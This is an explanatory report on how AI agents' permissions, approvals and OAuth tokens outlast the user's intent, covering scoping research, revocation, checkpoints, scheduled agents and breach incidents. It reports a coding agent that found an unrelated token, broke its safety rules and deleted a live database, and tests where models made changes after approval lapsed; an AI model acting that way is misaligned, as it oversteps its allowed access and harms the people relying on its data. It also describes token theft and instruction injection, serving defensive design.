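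The results are all-or-nothing because the systems differ in this rule and every case was built to trigger it. They confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how often agents would misuse old access in ordinary work. In fourteen tasks on real Python projects, none of the systems, including one that gave the agent full access, executed a forbidden action.

Closing grants also prevented some runs from finishing. In a further set of runs on those projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while a system that kept every grant completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or had no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask again. In these cases, the user can at least see that the work is unfinished.

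The contracts are the main obstacle to wider use. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long they take to write or whether two people would write the same one. PORTICO also inherits any mistake in them, so if a contract allows the wrong file, the agent can access it.

For a designer with limited time, rejecting old handles matters more than hiding them. Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that showed the agent a broad list of options but applied the same checks to each action, and it executed no forbidden actions either. With the broad list, the agent made 84 blocked attempts in one group of tests, compared with 67 under PORTICO, and 39 in another, compared with 48, so it isn't clear that a shorter list changes what agents try to do.

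### Taking the limits from the user's request

Few people would write a contract for a task as small as sending one invoice reminder. PAuth and Progent, the two task-scoped systems from the earlier attack tests, instead derive the limits from the user's request.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, designed PAuth so that each outside service checks the agent's requests against the user's own words. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

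1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it.
2. Each service uses a language model to translate the text into a short program, and derives from it the exact request it should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi card of balance ÷ 4, on condition that balance > 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that links the figure to that query.
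4. Chase checks the signature, works out that 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and accepts a payment of $300 to the card. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

The user never has to approve the $300, and no general permission to make transfers remains afterwards. In tests with 100 fully worded tasks, every task ran without an approval prompt, and all 634 requests that departed from a task triggered one. With looser wording, 71 of the 100 tasks still ran without a prompt. The others left out a detail or referred to something like a file, so the service couldn't work out in advance what to expect.

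The 634 requests changed an input such as the amount or recipient, used a different tool, or skipped a condition. Sharma and colleagues don't list a repeat of a correct payment among them. They also note that PAuth authorises an agent rather than a session, so the service has to stop an agent from replaying an authorised request in another session. For payments and emails, designers should therefore check that a request matches the task and also allow it only once. Each service has to install the check or sit behind a trusted program that performs it, and the checker has to read the user's request.

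Progent needs no changes to outside services. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place the check between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that lists the tools the agent may use and the inputs it may give them. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

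A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can update an agent's policy without approval only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict the agent's messages to that name without asking. Adding an email tool would need approval, as 6% of updates did in the tests. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies, so a hijacked model can't pass off a wider policy as a narrower one.

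Two of Progent's settings can let permissions drift again. One approves wider policies automatically, which removes the protection against permissions growing gradually within a task. The other is a generic policy that a person writes once and that applies to every task. Progent checks this policy first, and if it allows a call, the task's own policy can't block the call. A reviewer should check the generic policy for old approvals that someone has made permanent.

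Under any task-scoped rule, a user who approves a reminder to one customer on Monday has to approve Tuesday's reminder to another. With PAuth, the agent would probably also need approval for any text it writes itself, because a service can't predict what a language model will write. In return, no attacks succeeded when Zhang and colleagues tested task-scoped rules. But a task like "Keep chasing late payers" never finishes, so a permission based on it would last as long as the one the user gave on day 8.

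### When permission ends during an action

A user might withdraw an approval while the agent's request is already on its way to the email service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes two safe ways to handle this. The system can put the action and the withdrawal in a definite order, or it can check the permission again just before the action takes effect.

Telling an agent that its permission has ended helps but isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or some other condition for a change, lapsed partway through. Without a notice of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in 1 run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. A small Qwen model still made the change 15 times, and in 12 of those it had sent the final request together with the preparatory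 one, before any notice could arrive.

The service therefore has to check the permission and make the change in a single indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the extra checking added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds.

This is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because no single step covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a single-use permit for one exact change with a short expiry time. But a reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the change can happen up to

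τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With a ten-second reservation, someone who clicks "revoke" just after that moment may see the change go through almost ten seconds later. The screen should then say that the agent will stop within ten seconds, rather than that it has stopped.

Ending an agent's access between two linked steps can cause a different error. If the invoice agent emails a reminder but loses access to the accounts before recording it, the next run may send the customer a second reminder. The harness should let the agent record the reminder before ending its access, or record it on the agent's behalf.

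### Effects that outlast the permission

Ending a permission doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or erase what it has read. Some things the agent set up can also keep working after the permission ends. An agent with brief access to a mailbox could create a rule that forwards every future message, and one with brief access to a cloud account could create a new key. The harness should list these rules, keys and similar items as the agent creates them, then ask the user which to keep when the permission ends.

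Many of these effects can't be undone, so the last useful moment to check permission is just before they happen. A refusal at that point doesn't have to waste the work. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, three models fixed software bugs and then lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. When the service refused them, they published to a separately approved test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had named the test system as an alternative. Designers should also give their agents an approved alternative, such as letting the invoice agent save its reminder as a draft.

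### Restored sessions that revive old permissions

Many agents save checkpoints, copies of their state that they can restore after a crash or mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's records but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) warns that a single-use approval that has already been used can then appear unused. The checkpoint may also be old, because neither LangGraph, a framework for building agents, nor the coding agent Cline limits by default how long it keeps them.

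Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs across five agent systems and looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem after restoring | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something the agent relied on | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed | 11.4% |
| The agent did something different the second time | 67.7% |
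| The agent had no record of an effect it had already caused | 2.3% |

These figures overstate the danger to permissions because the researchers counted any difference that could change a task's outcome as relevant to security. The last row comes closest to a revived approval, and its figure is probably low because few of the tasks affected outside services. In a separate demonstration, the researchers got a payment workflow to pay twice on a single approval.

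Changing the order in which the agent acts and saves its progress doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that sent messages, made payments or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it saved first, typically because it skipped an action it had never taken.

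The outside service needs its own record of the reminders it has received. If every reminder carries a unique number, the service can refuse a second message with the same number, even if the restored agent's state shows the first as unsent. Used approvals and revocations should be stored where restoring a session doesn't change them, and the harness should close all temporary grants when it restores a session.

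Saved grants should also contain actual dates. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in saved state, such as "now" and "currently", whose meaning depended on context. A grant that lasts "until the end of today" could renew every time someone restores the session.

A reviewer can test this by approving a harmless action once and letting it run. The reviewer then restores a checkpoint from just after the approval and checks whether the agent can repeat the action without a new approval prompt.

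### When the day-1 approval should have ended

The approval for the first reminder and the agent's access to the invoice should both have ended as soon as the email service accepted the message and the harness recorded the acceptance. The harness should rely on the service's reply because the agent could be wrong about whether the email went out. If no reply comes, the harness should find out whether the service accepted the message before anyone tries again.

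The approval also needs to expire if the agent never uses it. The end of the working day would be a reasonable limit, or earlier if the customer pays, because the user didn't agree to send a reminder about a settled invoice.

The button was for one reminder, so the permission doesn't cover a second, even if the real task was arguably to get the invoice paid. Defining the task that broadly would keep the permission open for weeks, and whether to press a customer again is a new decision that depends on how they responded. A user who wants follow-ups can approve a fixed number of them with an end date.

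Under this rule, the agent would have had no permission to send anything by day 2, so the second reminder on day 3 would have needed its own approval. But the credentials behind the two connectors would still have worked.

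## Issuing credentials that outlast the click

Those credentials keep working because the email service made its own record when the user connected the account. That record lists the agent and the kinds of access it has, but not the invoice, and it doesn't change after the agent sends the reminder.

Most connectors to large services create that record through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets a program use someone's account without receiving the password.

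### From the consent screen to silent renewal

When the user presses "Connect email" on day 1, the usual sequence is:

1. The harness sends the user's browser to a page on the email service's own site, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls each of these named permissions a scope.
2. The user signs in there and sees a consent screen that describes the scopes. The user clicks "Allow".
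3. The service sends the browser back to the harness with an authorisation code. The code works only once, and the standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The harness exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived credential that it attaches to every request. If it asked for offline access, which means access while the user is away, it normally receives a refresh token too.
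5. The harness stores the tokens, perhaps in the operating system's password store, in the vendor's database or in an ordinary file.
6. When the access token expires, the harness sends the refresh token to the service and gets a new access token. The user sees nothing.

The user decides only at step 2, but step 6 can repeat for months. Most refresh tokens from Microsoft's identity platform last 90 days, and the platform issues a new one each time a program uses the old one. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use. A job that runs every week would keep its access under either system until a person or a company policy ended it.

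Some connectors skip all this and require the user to paste in an API key, a string that a service accepts in place of a sign-in. Many API keys have no expiry date, and employers can easily overlook them. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, points out that giving an API key to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, creates no OAuth grant. Security tools that monitor only OAuth grants will miss the key.

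### What an approval prompt doesn't limit

An agent can ask for approval before every email and still hold a token that would let it send thousands. Gmail has a scope for sending email without reading the mailbox, but no scope that limits sending to one customer or one message. Its scope for managing drafts also allows sending, so an agent that a user connected only to write drafts may hold a credential that can send them.

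Like the monitor described earlier, an approval prompt has no effect on requests that bypass it. A script, another program or a thief on a different computer can use a copied token to contact the service directly, and the service will carry out the request.

Muse offers finer control than most OAuth scopes. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can separate reading from writing and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A separate program called Sentinel then allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. But limits of this kind apply only to requests that pass through the checking program, and don't change what a service would accept from someone who had copied the token.

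### How long access lasts after someone ends it

Suppose the invoice agent's access tokens last one hour and its refresh token lasts 90 days. The user connects the email account at 09:00 on 1 March. The harness can last use the refresh token just before 09:00 on 30 May, and the access token it gets then works for another hour, so one click has given the agent access for 90 days and an hour. If each renewal restarts the 90 days, as it does at Microsoft, the weekly job keeps the access from ever expiring.

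Now suppose that someone revokes the connection at 14:20, and the service issued the current access token at 14:00. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so this one would work until 15:00, which is 40 minutes after the revocation. In general, if an access token lasts *A* and the revocation happens at time *r*, access ends no later than

r + A

A service that looks up every token in a central list can end access almost at once, but it has to do the lookup on every request.

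The refresh token makes a much bigger difference, and whether it survives depends on who acts and where:

| Who acts | What they do | How long access can continue |
|---|---|---|
| User | Withdraws the approval in the harness but leaves the email account connected | The rest of the 90 days plus an hour, or without limit if renewals restart the clock |
| User | Clicks "Disconnect" in the agent, which deletes only its own copies of the tokens | This agent stops at once, but any other copy works as in the row above |
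| User | Removes the agent on the email service's own account page | Up to one hour |
| Email service | Revokes every token it has issued to the agent's vendor | Up to one hour |
| Employer | Turns off the user's company sign-in, which the email service doesn't check at renewal | The rest of the 90 days plus an hour, or without limit |
| Employer | Suspends the user's account at the email service | Up to one hour |

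A "Disconnect" button should therefore revoke tokens as well as delete files. Where the service supports it, the harness should use RFC 7009, a 2013 standard that lets programs tell a service to stop accepting a token. Reviewers can check this by connecting a test account, copying its access and refresh tokens, clicking "Disconnect" and trying the copies. The refresh token should fail immediately, and the access token within its stated lifetime.

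An agent can also do a lot in an hour. At one email a second, it could send 2,400 emails in the 40 minutes after the revocation. Short-lived tokens make a stolen copy less useful, but they offer little protection against mistakes an agent makes within minutes.

### Six choices to make before the user clicks "Allow"

The designer has to decide whose identity the agent uses, how narrow its scopes are, whether it needs offline access, how long its tokens last, where the harness stores them, and whether a copied token works elsewhere. Making these decisions in order helps because an early one can make a later one unnecessary. For instance, an agent without offline access has no refresh token to protect.

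An agent that acts under the user's own identity may be able to reach anything that person can, and the service's log may not show which of them acted. That is acceptable for a single reminder sent while the user is watching. If the agent will keep sending reminders, the firm could give it its own account, with access only to overdue invoices and a mailbox for reminders. The log then shows which actions were the agent's. But the account doesn't close when its creator changes jobs, so it needs a named owner. It can also let employees use the agent to get data they couldn't open themselves.

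The designer should next choose the narrowest scopes the service offers and read what they include, because a name like "drafts" can be misleading. If even the narrowest scope is too wide, the designer can put a small program between the agent and the service. For email, the restricted sending tool described earlier could hold the credential instead of the agent.

The agent doesn't need offline access on day 1, because the user is present and the job takes a minute. Without a refresh token, the agent's access would end within the hour even if everyone forgot about it. The harness could request offline access on day 8, when the user makes the job weekly, so that the user sees a consent screen when the permission becomes a standing one. Many products instead request offline access at the first connection, which saves the user a second sign-in but removes the later consent screen.

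How long a refresh token should last depends on the work, but it should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if it goes unused for too long. Use shouldn't postpone the fixed date, for the same reason that a job's own activity shouldn't count as use when a harness looks for forgotten permissions. Because legitimate jobs will also stop on that date, the harness should warn the owner a week or two beforehand and show what the agent has done with the access, so that the owner can make an informed decision about renewing it.

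The harness should store tokens where the agent can't read them. An agent that can run commands and open files can use any credential in those files, whatever job the credential was for. According to Columbus, Muse keeps credentials for connected services outside the part of its cloud machine where the agent runs, and Sentinel inserts the real token as a request leaves. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that standing credentials preserve an agent's autonomy but increase risk, and that Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the runtime around it.

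Storing a token separately from the agent stops the agent from copying it, but a hijacked agent can still ask the harness to use it in a harmful request. The harness therefore also has to check each request.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy of one can use it. A service can instead tie a token to the program that received it. The standard for this is one of three that help with the weaknesses described so far.

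### Exchanging, describing and binding tokens

Token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardised in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another suited to the next step. The invoice agent's harness could trade the user's broad token for one that works only at the email service, only for sending, and only for five minutes. The new token can name both the user and the agent, so the service can record that the agent sent the email on the user's behalf. If the agent passes part of the job to a helper agent, another exchange can produce a token that also names the helper.

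However, the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the original. Its scope depends on the issuing server's policy. The exchange also happens only once, so revoking the original token may not revoke the new one. The new token should therefore expire within minutes, especially if the system can't pass on a revocation.

Ordinary scopes can't describe a specific action. RFC 9396, published in May 2023, lets a program send the service a structured description of what it wants to do. One of the RFC's own examples is a payment of a stated amount to a named recipient. The invoice agent could ask to send the standard reminder about one invoice to the contact on that invoice. The consent screen could show exactly that, and the service could refuse anything else.

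This comes close to a credential that allows only what the user approved. It works only if the email service has defined such a request and enforces its limits. The standard also doesn't make a permission single-use, so the service would have to count the reminders. Unlike with PAuth, the program asking for access has to specify the details itself.

RFC 9449, from September 2023, makes a stolen token harder to use. The method is called DPoP, short for demonstrating proof of possession:

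1. The harness creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key. The service ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With each later request, the harness sends the token and a short signed statement that gives the web address, the type of request and the time.
4. The service checks the signature against the key tied to the token. Someone who has copied only the token can't produce a valid statement.

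DPoP doesn't help if the thief also copies the private key or controls the computer that signs the statements. Hardware that never releases the key prevents copying, but a thief who controls the computer can still use the key to sign. DPoP also doesn't limit what the agent itself may do. An agent with a bound token for the whole mailbox can still send any email the scopes allow.

### Standards for agent identity and delegation

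None of these three standards was written specifically for AI agents. Newer work is meant to show which agent is acting, for whom, and with whose agreement. Much of it is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFCs, and at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Work | What it proposes | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* | An employer's sign-in system approves connections between a program and a service | Draft that the IETF's OAuth working group adopted in 2025 |
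| *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* | The consent screen and the token identify the particular agent | Individual draft submitted to the IETF in May 2025 |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Agents use existing standards for software identity and OAuth instead of a new protocol | Individual draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026 |
| *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* | A project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents | NIST concept paper, February 2026 |

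Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it carries no IETF endorsement. A working group's draft has more support but can still change. Both expire after six months unless someone renews them, so a designer should check the current version before building on one.

The working group's draft matters most for the employer's rows in the earlier table. The agent asks the employer's sign-in system for a signed statement that this user may connect this program to this service, then exchanges the statement for an access token. The draft advises services not to issue a refresh token, so the agent has to go back to the employer's system when the access token expires. If the employer turned off the user's sign-in, the agent would lose access within about an hour instead of keeping it for the rest of the 90 days.

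The drawback is that employees no longer see individual consent screens. An administrator who approves an agent once may connect it for thousands of employees. That is a far larger standing permission than any one of them could have given, so somebody has to review the decision with corresponding care.

NIST's concept paper asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to a person. It sets no requirements. NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month, and in December 2025 it had published a draft report on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. Designers can use the published RFCs now where services support them, but anything specific to agents is likely to change.

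### The Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers.

Attackers stole those tokens and used them from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

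The attackers sent their own requests with stolen tokens, so a prompt in the chat agent would have made no difference. They exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself. The theft was so damaging because one company stored working credentials for hundreds of others. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to its clients, Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had been in its development platform between March and June. If they took the tokens then, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

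The tokens' scope limited some of the damage. The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connector to reach a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, but Larsen and colleagues state that the attackers could not have reached any account that wasn't connected to Drift. Binding the tokens to Salesloft's systems might have helped too, but only if the attackers couldn't access the private keys.

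Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. The notice to customers that day asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, gave no indication that anyone had stolen the tokens. A company that knew only to reconnect would invalidate its old tokens but would not know to find and change the passwords in the stolen records. On 28 August, Google widened its advice and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

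### The Vercel intrusion, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that attackers had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside company whose AI tool had access to a Google Workspace account.

Trend Micro traces the attack to about February, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. The attackers then used Context.ai's compromised Google Workspace OAuth tokens to get into Vercel, where they reached environment variables for a limited number of customers' projects. Developers often keep passwords and keys in such variables, so one stolen credential could lead to many more, as it did in the Salesloft case.

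Theft was again the direct cause. The breadth of the connection probably made it worse, because the thief was able to get from one AI tool into the hosting company's own systems. The connection's scopes may not have been excessive, since a tool that works across someone's email and documents may need wide access. An employer could still have required an administrator to approve the connection before any token was issued.

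Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel also found some breached customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the April incident, so not every compromised account should be attributed to the AI tool's access.

### The deleted production database, April 2026

The third incident involved no outsider. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), its founder described how a coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on.

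The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a testing environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. To do so, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and also made the volume's backups unavailable.

The owner had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account, the widest level Railway offers.

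The two accounts disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, which users can restrict further to one environment, but admits that the token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act, while the list mentions permissions for particular kinds of action only under OAuth. So even the narrowest token for managing the live site's domains might have been able to delete the site's database.

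The token's excessive scope caused the harm. The incident also shows how a retained credential can become permission for something else, because the token was still on disk when an agent with a different task looked for one. Neither account mentions a remembered approval. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and the agent broke them, which fits the earlier evidence that such rules influence a model but don't restrain it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

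PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered all the data. Deletions through Railway's API had taken effect immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since given the API the same delay. It also recommends that agents use its connector, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk, and has the user choose the workspaces and projects on the consent screen. This design would have left no account-wide token in a file. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, however, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue there because the tools are predefined is too strong.

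### The Muse flaws, September 2026

Security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September. Malware already running under the user's account could change an undocumented setting to send the app's dictation traffic to an attacker. It could then capture the token that controlled the agent. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) adds that the flaw let the malware inject instructions.

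Meta removed the setting from the app within a day and stressed that an attacker would already need access to the computer. Wardle replied that an attacker could get that access by tricking a user, for example into pasting in a command. Columbus reports that the flaw didn't defeat the separate store that holds credentials for connected services.

The attacker might not need those credentials. Someone who controls the agent can ask it to use its connections, and the harness will supply the tokens for any action its rules allow. In a demonstration, Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. A stolen session token would be more useful to an attacker with each service the user connected. A harness can make the token less useful to a thief by tying it to one device and requiring a new sign-in before a payment or a change to the agent's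 permissions.

Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) describes a different flaw that came to light the same week. It could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated cloud machine, which contains data such as emails and files. An outside researcher reported it through Meta's reward programme, and Meta initially gave it the third-highest of five severity levels. Neither Columbus nor Reuters mentions any victims of either flaw.

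Meta's response to the second flaw included a clearer safety warning in Muse. A warning may persuade some people to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't disconnect the ones they connected earlier for finished jobs.

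## Turning a button press into a scheduled job

On day 8 of the invoice case, the user sets the reminder job to start automatically every week. Until then, a person had started every reminder and could stop if something looked odd. Other jobs start when an event happens, such as an email arriving, or when another program sends a request.

There may be nobody to answer a prompt when the job runs. The agent works on new material each time, such as a different set of overdue invoices or a customer's email that nobody at the firm has read. The schedule can also outlast the reason for it, for example if the firm starts phoning late payers instead.

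A user can even get a scheduled job without asking for one. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account may create a task called "Weekly finances update". A weekly summary is fairly harmless, but the user agreed to a connection and got a recurring job as well. Anthropic doesn't let scheduled tasks in its Claude Cowork agent use linked personal finance accounts.

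### What Claude Code saves

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) launched the product's cloud jobs in April. The company now calls them scheduled tasks and still labels them a research preview, so details may change. They run on Anthropic's servers by default, even when the user's laptop is closed. When someone creates one, Claude Code saves these settings:

| What it saves | What each run gets |
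|---|---|
| Prompt and model | The same instructions, normally in a new session |
| Code repositories | A fresh copy of each one |
| Environment | A set level of internet access, and any stored settings |
| Connectors | Every service the user had connected when they created the task, unless they removed it |
| Triggers | A start at set times, on a request from another program, or after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub |

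The connector default is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic advises users to remove connectors the task doesn't need, because the agent can use any of them during a run, including to change data. On day 8, the invoice job would include the firm's chat and calendar if the user had connected them for other work. The payments connector from day 30 apparently wouldn't be added to the existing job automatically, but it would be included if the user deleted and recreated the job.

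The agent acts as the user, so its messages and code changes carry the user's name. The scheduled task belongs to the user's account, which teammates don't share. After the user changes jobs on day 90, whoever takes over the invoices might not know the task exists.

A task that other programs can start has its own web address and token. The token works as soon as the user generates it, before they save any other changes. Anyone who has it can start a run and include text in the request. In May 2026, Anthropic added this text to the saved prompt as if the user had typed it. Claude Code now labels the text as untrusted data and instructs the model to ignore any commands in it unless the user has written otherwise in the saved prompt. This is an improvement, but it still depends on the model following the label.

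Another protection has become looser. In May, a run could by default upload code only to branches (separate lines of work) whose names started with "claude/". According to the current documentation, runs usually upload to those branches unless the prompt names another, and users should set firm limits on GitHub. Anyone who created a job under the old rule should check whether GitHub now enforces the limit they relied on.

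### When a run needs approval

Until recently, these runs had no approval prompts, according to the May documentation. New cloud sessions now start in auto mode if it is available. A run can still stop for a prompt, such as when an action matches an ask rule or after repeated blocks. It then waits until someone opens it and answers. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* still lists cloud runs as having no prompts, so a designer should test whether they stop for one.

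Anthropic also specifies that the saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during a run. "Remind the late payers", saved on day 8, sets the agent's task each Monday, but it doesn't count as the user's approval of that Monday's emails. This is a good defence against drift, but the automated reviewer can still let the emails through without a person's approval unless an ask rule covers the email tool.

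In the list of past runs, "successful" means only that the run ended without a technical failure. The agent may still have left the work undone because a request was blocked or a tool was missing. The owner has to open the run to find out.

Scheduled tasks on the user's own computer, by contrast, can stall at permission prompts, so Anthropic suggests running a new task once and selecting "always allow" at each prompt. That makes the click from day 3 a routine part of setting up a job. The user judges one week's invoices, and later runs reuse that answer for invoices that didn't exist when the user gave it. The task's page lists these saved approvals and lets the user revoke them, so they are easier to find than rules in a general settings file.

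The builder of a connector can prevent such approvals by marking a tool as requiring user interaction. Claude Code then asks every time and offers no "always allow" option. An unattended job that uses the tool will stall on every run, so the marking suits payments better than routine reminders.

Local tasks also keep their prompts in an ordinary file, and edits take effect on the next run. A task needs approval each time it uses the official tool to change its own prompt, but a direct edit to the file could change the job without that approval. Reviewers should therefore check which other programs and agents can write to the file.

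### Scheduled agents from OpenAI and Google

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run without the user present and pause when an action needs approval. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Automations* described a different default for Codex, whose unattended coding jobs run without asking for approval if company policy permits it. Actions outside the sandbox fail, but a saved rule can let a command run there, so an approval saved in an ordinary session may matter more in an unattended one.

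In September, OpenAI also launched dots, agents that work continuously towards a user's goals and look for useful things to do. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that when a dot has no assigned task, it can only read from connected apps. An automated reviewer checks actions that could affect accounts or share information. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot caught the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that users can also write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them.

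Gemini Spark, Google's equivalent, can start a task at a set time, when a matching email arrives, or when something happens in the news. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the limits below.

| Product | What can start a run | What happens to sensitive actions | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud tasks | Clock, another program, GitHub event | An automated reviewer decides, and some actions wait for the user | Hourly caps on runs |
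| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Clock, or activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | The task pauses if approval is required | 3 to 15 active tasks on most plans, and 720 event-triggered runs a day |
| Codex automations (May 2026) | Clock | No prompt if company policy permits, and the sandbox blocks what lies outside it | Sandbox settings |
| Dots | The user's goals, or the agent's own search for work | An automated reviewer checks them, and users can require approval | Read-only access when there is no task |
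| Gemini Spark | Clock, email, news and other topics | Google advises users not to schedule them | 50 active schedules, with 15 tasks running at once |

Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* gives the most cautious advice. It advises users not to schedule important or sensitive actions, because they may be offline and unable to stop a mistake. This is sensible, but it depends on users reading the advice and recognising which of their jobs are sensitive.

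Defaults also change. Keverenge reported in September that dots were off for large organisations until an administrator enabled them. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they became available from 18 November unless the administrator opted out, so an administrator who did nothing now allowed them.

Many new users have no administrator to make such choices. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google's Tasks in Gemini was now free in six countries. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December.

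Both companies are also developing workplace agents that have their own identities instead of using an employee's. Google's will have their own Gmail accounts, according to Hale's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (2026). OpenAI has previewed specialist dots with their own credentials for a single job, and has tested them on invoice processing.

### Handling an action that nobody is there to approve

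Developers who build their own scheduled agents may get no approval prompts from a harness. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* explains that a program that contacts an outside service directly isn't making a tool call, so the harness's permission rules don't apply. The program has an approval step only if the developer writes one. The lecture also warns against treating an operator's absence as permission to go ahead.

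| Choice | What it suits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Payments, deletions and anything the job shouldn't need | The work stays unfinished, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Queue for the user | Unusual cases, such as a disputed invoice | The request goes stale, or the user approves a long list without reading it |
| Permit in advance within limits | Frequent actions that differ in only a few ways | The limits are too wide, or nobody reviews them |
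| Send to an automated reviewer | Varied actions that are hard to list beforehand | The reviewer lacks context or reads too much into the prompt |

A queue works best when the approval applies to one finished draft. In the lecture's design, the program prepares the exact action and calculates a hash of it. The stored approval contains that hash, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a single-use random number. Just before acting, the program checks that the draft and the facts it relies on haven't changed. If they have, it must prepare a new draft and ask again.

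The 15 minutes start when the person approves, so the agent can prepare a reminder overnight and wait until morning for an answer. The customer may have paid by then, but the final check would catch that.

UT Austin recommends this exact approval for every email with consequences outside the organisation, and approval from two people for irreversible actions such as deleting data. The first rule would forbid a weekly job that sends reminders without asking. It is right for an agent that writes its own emails, but for a fixed reminder to a known contact, it would mostly produce near-identical drafts that people would soon approve without reading.

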